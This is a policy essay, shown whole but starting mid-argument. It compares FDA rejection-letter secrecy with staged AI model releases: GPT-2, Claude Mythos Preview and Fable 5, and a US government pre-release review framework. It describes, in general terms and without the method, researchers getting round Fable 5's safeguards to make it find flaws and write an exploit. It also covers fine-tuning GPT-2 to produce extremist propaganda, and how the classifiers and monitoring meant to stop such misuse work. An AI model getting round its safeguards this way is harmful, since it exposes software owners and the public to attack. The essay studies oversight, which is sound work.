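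Summit did much better than the typical company in Lurie's study. It announced the refusal promptly and gave the central reason, and it had told investors in an earlier filing that the FDA considered a survival benefit necessary. But outsiders got a fuller account from the letter within two days. They had waited more than three and a half years to learn of the March 2023 warning. Publishing refusal letters does not shorten that wait, because the FDA writes them at the end of a review.

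### Trade secrets, unfinished evidence and share prices

The legal objection to publishing rejection letters is serious. FDA rules treat even the existence of an unannounced application as confidential. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said publishing some letters was "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). The agency's planned rule would remove the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, but it might not settle how much of a letter the FDA may publish.

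Companies also worry that published letters help their rivals. According to the April petition, one letter, to Immedica Pharma, gave competitors a "roadmap" to approval. The concern has some merit, because a company that pays for a failed trial learns what the FDA will not accept, and a published letter gives competitors that lesson for free. If this happened often, fewer companies might want to go first. But a competitor that does not know about the failure may repeat it, putting patients at risk in a trial that the FDA was always going to reject. The argument for secrecy is strongest for manufacturing methods, which the FDA already removes, and weakest for evidence that a drug harmed people.

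European practice suggests the problem is manageable. The European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* describes a proposal to make applicants justify each redaction, as Europe does. That would answer part of Gottlieb's complaint, since the company would do more of the work.

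Another objection is that the argument between the company and the FDA is unfinished when the letter is written. The company may have more data on the way, or may think the FDA has misread what it sent. After the FDA refused to approve its treatment for a muscle disease, Capricor Therapeutics said that the agency had published the letter without warning and had misinterpreted the company's results. The AEC used a similar argument in 1956 to withhold the safety committee's letter on the Fermi reactor, and much the same answer applies to both cases. Capricor could publish its reply, and readers could then compare it with the FDA's letter.

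Publication can also hurt a small company's share price, and selling shares may be its main way to raise money for the next trial. But secrecy shifts some of the loss to people who buy the shares without knowing why the FDA refused the drug. Analysts told BioSpace, in *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, that companies had become more forthcoming since the letters began to appear. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced that the FDA had refused its drug. However, the analysts benefit from the policy, and one of them, Ritu Baral, had not seen anyone measure the change. Repeating Lurie's study on the new letters would be a good way to test their claim.

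Under the petition's proposal, the FDA would still publish its rejection letters, but it would first notify the company and allow ten days for objections. That seems reasonable if it makes redaction more reliable, but the public would again have only the company's version during those ten days.

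## Staged release of AI models: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike drug companies, AI developers usually don't need approval to release a product, and some have used staged release for worrying models. The developer gives the model to a few users, or publishes a weaker version, and watches what happens before going further. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between stages is for work that reduces risk, such as monitoring for malicious use and researching possible harms.

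In a staged release, the developer deliberately leaves the safety question open and studies it while widening access, partly by watching what users do. This differs from both settling the question before public review and disputing it during the review. The operators of the Fermi reactor similarly raised its power in steps, but the AEC had licensed them first, whereas an AI developer sets its own steps.

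Staged release can expose harms that appear only when outsiders use a product, but it also makes the early users, and anyone they harm, part of the test.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

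In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

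At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced the staged plan in May, along with the second version. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model with more parameters is usually more capable.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's published reasoning or findings |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of feared misuses |
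| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Readers found the text convincing, and software could not detect it reliably enough |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

From May, OpenAI also shared the two larger versions with selected researchers so they could study them before their public release.

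### What the partners found

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed articles written with GPT-2. 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% measures what a person could do with GPT-2 rather than what the model could do alone.

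Cornell later asked people to score the text's credibility out of ten. According to OpenAI, the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. That argument is reasonable for the last step, but the increase was much larger at the August step. If a developer compares each version only with the one before it, the total increase can be large even though no single step looks dangerous.

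Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the model then produced propaganda for each ideology. Other partners studied the model's biases and whether further training made its text harder to detect.

Detection was the weakest part of the defence. In August OpenAI wrote that a usable detector probably had to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. Its own detector later caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and a website ran it on a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written. It would catch 9,500 of those but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI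 published its detector anyway to help other researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help people evade it.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no cases of misuse. It admitted that it could not know about every threat. It also concluded that laboratories could coordinate their releases, though with difficulty, and that combining staged release with private sharing was likely to be a foundation of responsible publication.

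In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans. The partners found that extremists could use the model and that detection was unreliable, but OpenAI went ahead with the next release. That may have been the right decision, since the smaller public versions already posed much of the same risk. But in its posts OpenAI had listed factors it would weigh without naming a result that would stop the release, so outsiders could not check its decision against a standard.

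### The critics and the copy

Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and damaging their field's habit of openness. People working on AI policy were mostly pleased that someone had started to develop rules for publishing risky research, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had shown the full model to journalists while refusing it to academics. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker fixes it. Nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

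In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), the researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to publicise GPT-2's abilities and release the model, perhaps after a short, fixed delay. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying it.

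The warning about copying soon proved correct. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-sized copy. Some had chosen to hold back their own larger models, so OpenAI's example had some influence. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the original. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did the work, largely by adapting another group's code. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. The group argued that anyone determined could do the same, and that publishing the model would help people build better detectors.

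OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By then the last stage was more useful as a demonstration than as protection. The delay had kept a full-sized GPT-2 from the public for about six months, but nobody has shown that it prevented any harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

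Dario Amodei, who had helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement, was running Anthropic when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was skilled at hacking, Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public at all.

A hacker needs to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was very good at both. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

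*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take control of a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The company had not set out to train these skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

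*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives that ability as a main reason for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Two of the objections to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 are much weaker here. Hacking tools are closer to Zhang's destructive technologies, since knowing that attackers have a new tool doesn't protect an unpatched server. EFF's complaint about the comparison with responsible disclosure no longer applies, because software has makers who can fix it.

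Anthropic called its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a differential access programme, meaning it gives defenders a tool before attackers can get an equivalent.

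### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic published test results, a system card and technical accounts of a few flaws that developers had already fixed. It withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of the findings it was holding back. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if even one letter of the document changes. Anthropic promised to publish each report no later than 135 days after telling the software's developer about the flaw. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and confirm that the company already had the report in April. The hashes stop Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but until it publishes the reports, they don't show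 whether the flaws are real or serious.

Anthropic hired outside security experts to check a sample of 198 flaw reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as Claude Mythos Preview in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the rate may be different for the thousands they did not see.

Most outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, quotes a sceptic who complained about this. The British government's AI Security Institute was able to evaluate the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model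 had completed it.

### Epoch AI's check of the claims

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measured exploit-writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already publicly available, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

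Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better. Other comparisons used tests so easy for both models that a large difference in ability barely affected the scores.

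The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in public databases was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had put as much effort into using them. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that the model was better than the AI tools the project already used.

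Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. This is useful because people still have to check what the model finds. Anthropic's decision looks sound on this evidence, since the ability that worried the company most is also the one outsiders could best confirm.

### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

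By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 of them, or 6%. Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security, points out that by "disclosed" Anthropic meant reported to the maintainers, not made public. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported and 629 fixed, or 12%, as of 2 November.

The security firm VulnCheck published a harsher count about five months after the launch. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic said it had made, VulnCheck found 202 marked as fixed in the company's public ledger, less than 1%. Another 2,096 had been reported to maintainers without a confirmed fix. The 1% figure is a little unfair, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, but it shows that the backlog is in reviewing and reporting flaws. By November, Claude models had found almost 38,000 possible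 flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, so most of the rest may be real too.

These counts also leave out fixes that Anthropic's partners made to their own products. In May Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But a patch protects only people who install it, and Anthropic does not claim that people have installed these patches.

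### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic began the next stage on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the first, by launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview but with safeguards and for general use. According to the information site mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to trusted partners.

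On one test of complete cyberattacks that Epoch AI cites, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 only 16.6%. The user therefore gets much less help if the safeguards recognise a dangerous request, but if they miss it, the user may get the help that Anthropic thought too dangerous to offer the public in April.

Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and that it would first test the safeguards on a less capable Opus model. It never said that the world's software had to be repaired first, and it had not been. Less than three weeks before the launch, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Safety at the second stage therefore depended mostly on the safeguards. Project Glasswing's trusted users had no reason to attack these, so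 they could teach Anthropic little about them.

### Who chose the early users, and who could object

OpenAI used its stages mainly to see whether people would misuse a small model before it released a bigger one. Anthropic used its first stage mainly to give defenders time to make repairs. The release of Fable 5 was the real test of whether safeguards would hold up in public use.

Both companies chose their own early users. OpenAI picked academic partners, who had some reason to look for problems. Anthropic picked organisations with important software to protect, which made sense for a repair programme, but these organisations had less reason to question the release itself. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) puts the number of organisations with access at roughly 50. Open-source maintainers could apply to join, and in October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals,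 though it still decided who qualified.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. The board would bring in a wider range of people and let testers publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing, but did not offer to let that body decide on releases.

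Neither company let outsiders appeal its decision to anyone who could overrule it. EFF and Zhang could publish criticism, but OpenAI could ignore it. People who disagreed with OpenAI in 2019 could at least build the model themselves, as the Brown students did, but few critics of Anthropic could afford to do that in 2026.

### When staging stops working

If one stage of a release shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can withdraw it only if it still controls the model. OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 because it had published each version's weights, the files of parameters that anyone can download and run. If the August version had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could only have withheld the November one. Mythos Preview runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can cut off a user or end the whole programme. The later recall of Fable 5 was possible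 for the same reason. An attacker who loses access still keeps any exploit that the model has already written.

A developer can also lose control of a release by accident. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, which ended the staged release.

The other condition is that nobody else offers an equally capable model without the same limits. GPT-2 no longer met that condition after the Brown students' work. For Mythos Preview, the most likely threat is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead at launch, so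 an open-weight equivalent may take longer than that, but defenders cannot count on much more time. The number of flaws that Anthropic had reported but maintainers had not fixed rose from about 1,500 in late May to almost 4,500 in early November, nearly seven months after the launch.

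## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: AI models cleared in private by the US government

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter safeguard. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. No federal law required either company to get approval before release, but in both cases the public got the model only after officials and the developer had dealt with the matter in private.

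### Testing by agreement

For nearly two years, the government had been testing some models before their release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did much of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for making the results public. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* describes CAISI examining unreleased models with their safeguards weakened or removed, which shows what a user who bypassed the safeguards could do.

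This testing resembled the talks a reactor company has with NRC staff before it applies, except that no application followed. CAISI could tell a developer about a problem, but the developer decided whether to release the model.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the White House drafted an executive order to build on these tests. Officials invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would become licensing.

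### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It set the government's review period at 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models exceeded the threshold and so counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose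 "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorising a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing them. This limit applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Under a standard clause at the end, the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that felt badly treated under the framework could not sue on the basis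 of the order itself.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Soon after the launch on 9 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, soon afterwards met White House officials and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the officials decided to cut off access and Trump approved the decision. S&P Global reports that a Commerce Department official would not confirm or deny the Journal's account of Jassy's role when questioned in the House of Representatives.

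Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had warned the company of a national security threat before giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true if the officials in those calls presented the bypass as an ordinary safety problem, but it is unclear how much chance Anthropic had to answer the government's national security concern.

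Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut off both models worldwide, and Fable 5 was unavailable by 10 p.m.

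The Commerce Department had, in effect, used a law about foreigners to recall a product from Americans. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, states that the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which it had set Fable 5 to refuse as a precaution.

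Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed. According to The Decoder, she called the government's response wildly disproportionate and thought Amazon had flagged something defenders do, not attackers. The Decoder also reports that a source told Axios that officials were annoyed by a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of the launch, and that the dispute was less about the risk than about the company's relationship with the government.

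If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model for the same tasks. But the tests are better evidence about those tasks than about what else the bypass could do. A method that gets a model to do something easy might also get it to do something hard, and officials deciding within hours could reasonably have worried about this. Anthropic maintained that the method was narrow, and the government has published no technical analysis disputing this.

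Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company had made the model less useful in order to stop behaviour that it considered mostly harmless. The government accepted this solution, but we can't tell from that how much the risk fell.

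CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones already deserved that description, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker. But CAISI may have been judging the safeguards as a whole, while the Commerce Department was worried about a single gap. Outsiders can't tell without CAISI's own report, which puts them in the same position as investors who had only a drug company's summary of an FDA rejection letter.

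The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for testing, and quickly report significant bypasses.

### A problem common to every model

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to bypasses. If so, a government that withdrew a model whenever somebody found a bypass would eventually withdraw every model. It has to decide which bypasses are serious enough to justify withdrawal, and in June 2026 neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to do so.

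With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four measures:

- how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Officials could have used the scale on 12 June to explain why they disagreed.

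The regulators in the nuclear cases would have called this a generic issue. A public proceeding like the one on emergency cooling could settle how to judge bypasses without delaying any particular model. But Anthropic invited other companies to help write the scale that would be used to judge their own models.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post about the change with "Bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the restriction as part of a government review of cybersecurity risks.

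Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, which came out the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that Google also gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber in July.

The public knows what kind of problem the government raised with Fable 5 and how Anthropic responded. For GPT-5.6, it knows only that officials asked for a delay and then dropped their objection. The officials may have found something that OpenAI fixed, or found nothing and needed thirteen days to look. Either would be a reasonable use of a review, but outsiders can't learn anything about the model's safety from it.

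OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but refusing would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have valued the review, since Altman called the later review of its Astra model "productive".

### The framework finished in August

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later an unnamed official confirmed this but would not describe the framework. Protect Democracy quotes the official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them. On 4 August officials briefed a group of technology companies. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then, according to Semafor. Its article *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the officials planned a public event to promote the framework but told the companies they would not publish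 it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from three people who spoke to Axios. According to their account, relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), it covers only closed models, which stay on the developer's or its partners' computers. Developers place a model in a secure environment for the review, and their own employees have only limited use of it for 30 days. That limit would be a significant burden, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research.

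The exemption for open models is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before release, because nobody can recall an open model afterwards. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering adding them to the framework.

The test questions and the threshold are classified. The NSA has a leading role in the testing, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

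Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of documents that came with the reply:

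| Withheld record | Length | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential customer lists |

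The national security exemption applies only to records that the government has properly classified. In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Either the government classified it later or the official was mistaken, and a judge may have to decide which.

The first of the messages is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and the partial return of Mythos 5. Officials were therefore approving partners for a covered model more than a month before the framework was complete. They may have been using a draft, but the companies they were dealing with had not yet seen the framework.

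The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. There was no sign of a release by early December.

### Licensing without a licence

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the export controls turned a voluntary programme into a compulsory one. A company that knows the government can shut down its best model in an evening will probably agree to a review. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but only if they disclose what they have done and courts can review it.

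Several critics on the right make much the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

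Frazier and Rozenshtein, who are sometimes grouped with these critics, supported the order when they wrote in May, before Trump signed it. They thought early testing was worth some delay and warned that without a settled procedure, officials would bargain privately with each company and overreact in an emergency. The events of 12 June matched their warning fairly closely, although the order was in force by then.

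The system was less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. A reactor company has published rules to meet and can appeal against a refusal, whereas Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and a letter without specific reasons. It could have gone to court, and Just Security argues that judges would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no basis in law. But the government relied on an existing export law, and a lawsuit might have lasted longer than the model's commercial life. Anthropic negotiated instead and got its model back in less than three weeks.

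The lack of published reasons matters more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which was suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies they disliked. Without published reasons, people have to guess whether this happened to Fable 5. The evidence that it did is thin. It rests largely on the timing and an anonymous source, and the government also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later.

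Secret rules also affect companies that have never had a dispute with the government. A small developer can't sensibly volunteer for a review without knowing what it involves. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August briefing. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

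The White House's first answer is that it does not license anything. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, it denied overseeing AI models at all, saying that would be government overreach. The order's wording legally supports this answer, but the answer is a poor reason for secrecy. If the framework really is voluntary, the government should want every eligible company to read it.

### Compulsory testing

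OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press report in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and it has stopped publishing its research. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to that office informally, which worries people who want the test results kept out of politics.

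On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

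This would fix two faults of the June procedure, because every covered developer would face the same duty and the government could not hold a model indefinitely. The automatic release would protect developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it is risky because reviews of the hardest models to assess are also the most likely to run past the deadline, and those models would then be released before their reviews were finished. When a reactor's review runs late, the developer has to wait for it to finish. Making the review compulsory would not in itself make it more public.

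Conner cites two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to define when the government may restrict a model. These bills' chances may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that many Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, but that the party has not settled on an approach to AI law.

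### Which secrets security can justify

The Fable 5 case was a strict form of prior resolution, though it began after the launch. The government stopped the model over one open safety question and lifted the restriction only once it accepted Anthropic's answer. None of the US reactor cases described earlier came as close to being decided by a single doubt. But only Anthropic, its chosen experts and a few partners could dispute the doubt or the answer, and they did so in private.

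The need for speed is a good reason to keep part of this process private. If officials believe that a model on sale is helping attackers, they can't hold a hearing before they act, and a contested NRC case takes longer than most models stay at the frontier. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups can help developers but lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government testers. Neither argument is a reason for the government to stay silent once the emergency is over.

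Keeping the bypass itself secret was clearly justified while it still worked, because anyone who read the method could have used it. The same applies to software flaws that a model has found and nobody has fixed. The case for secrecy weakens after a repair, though a blocked method may still help someone find a variation.

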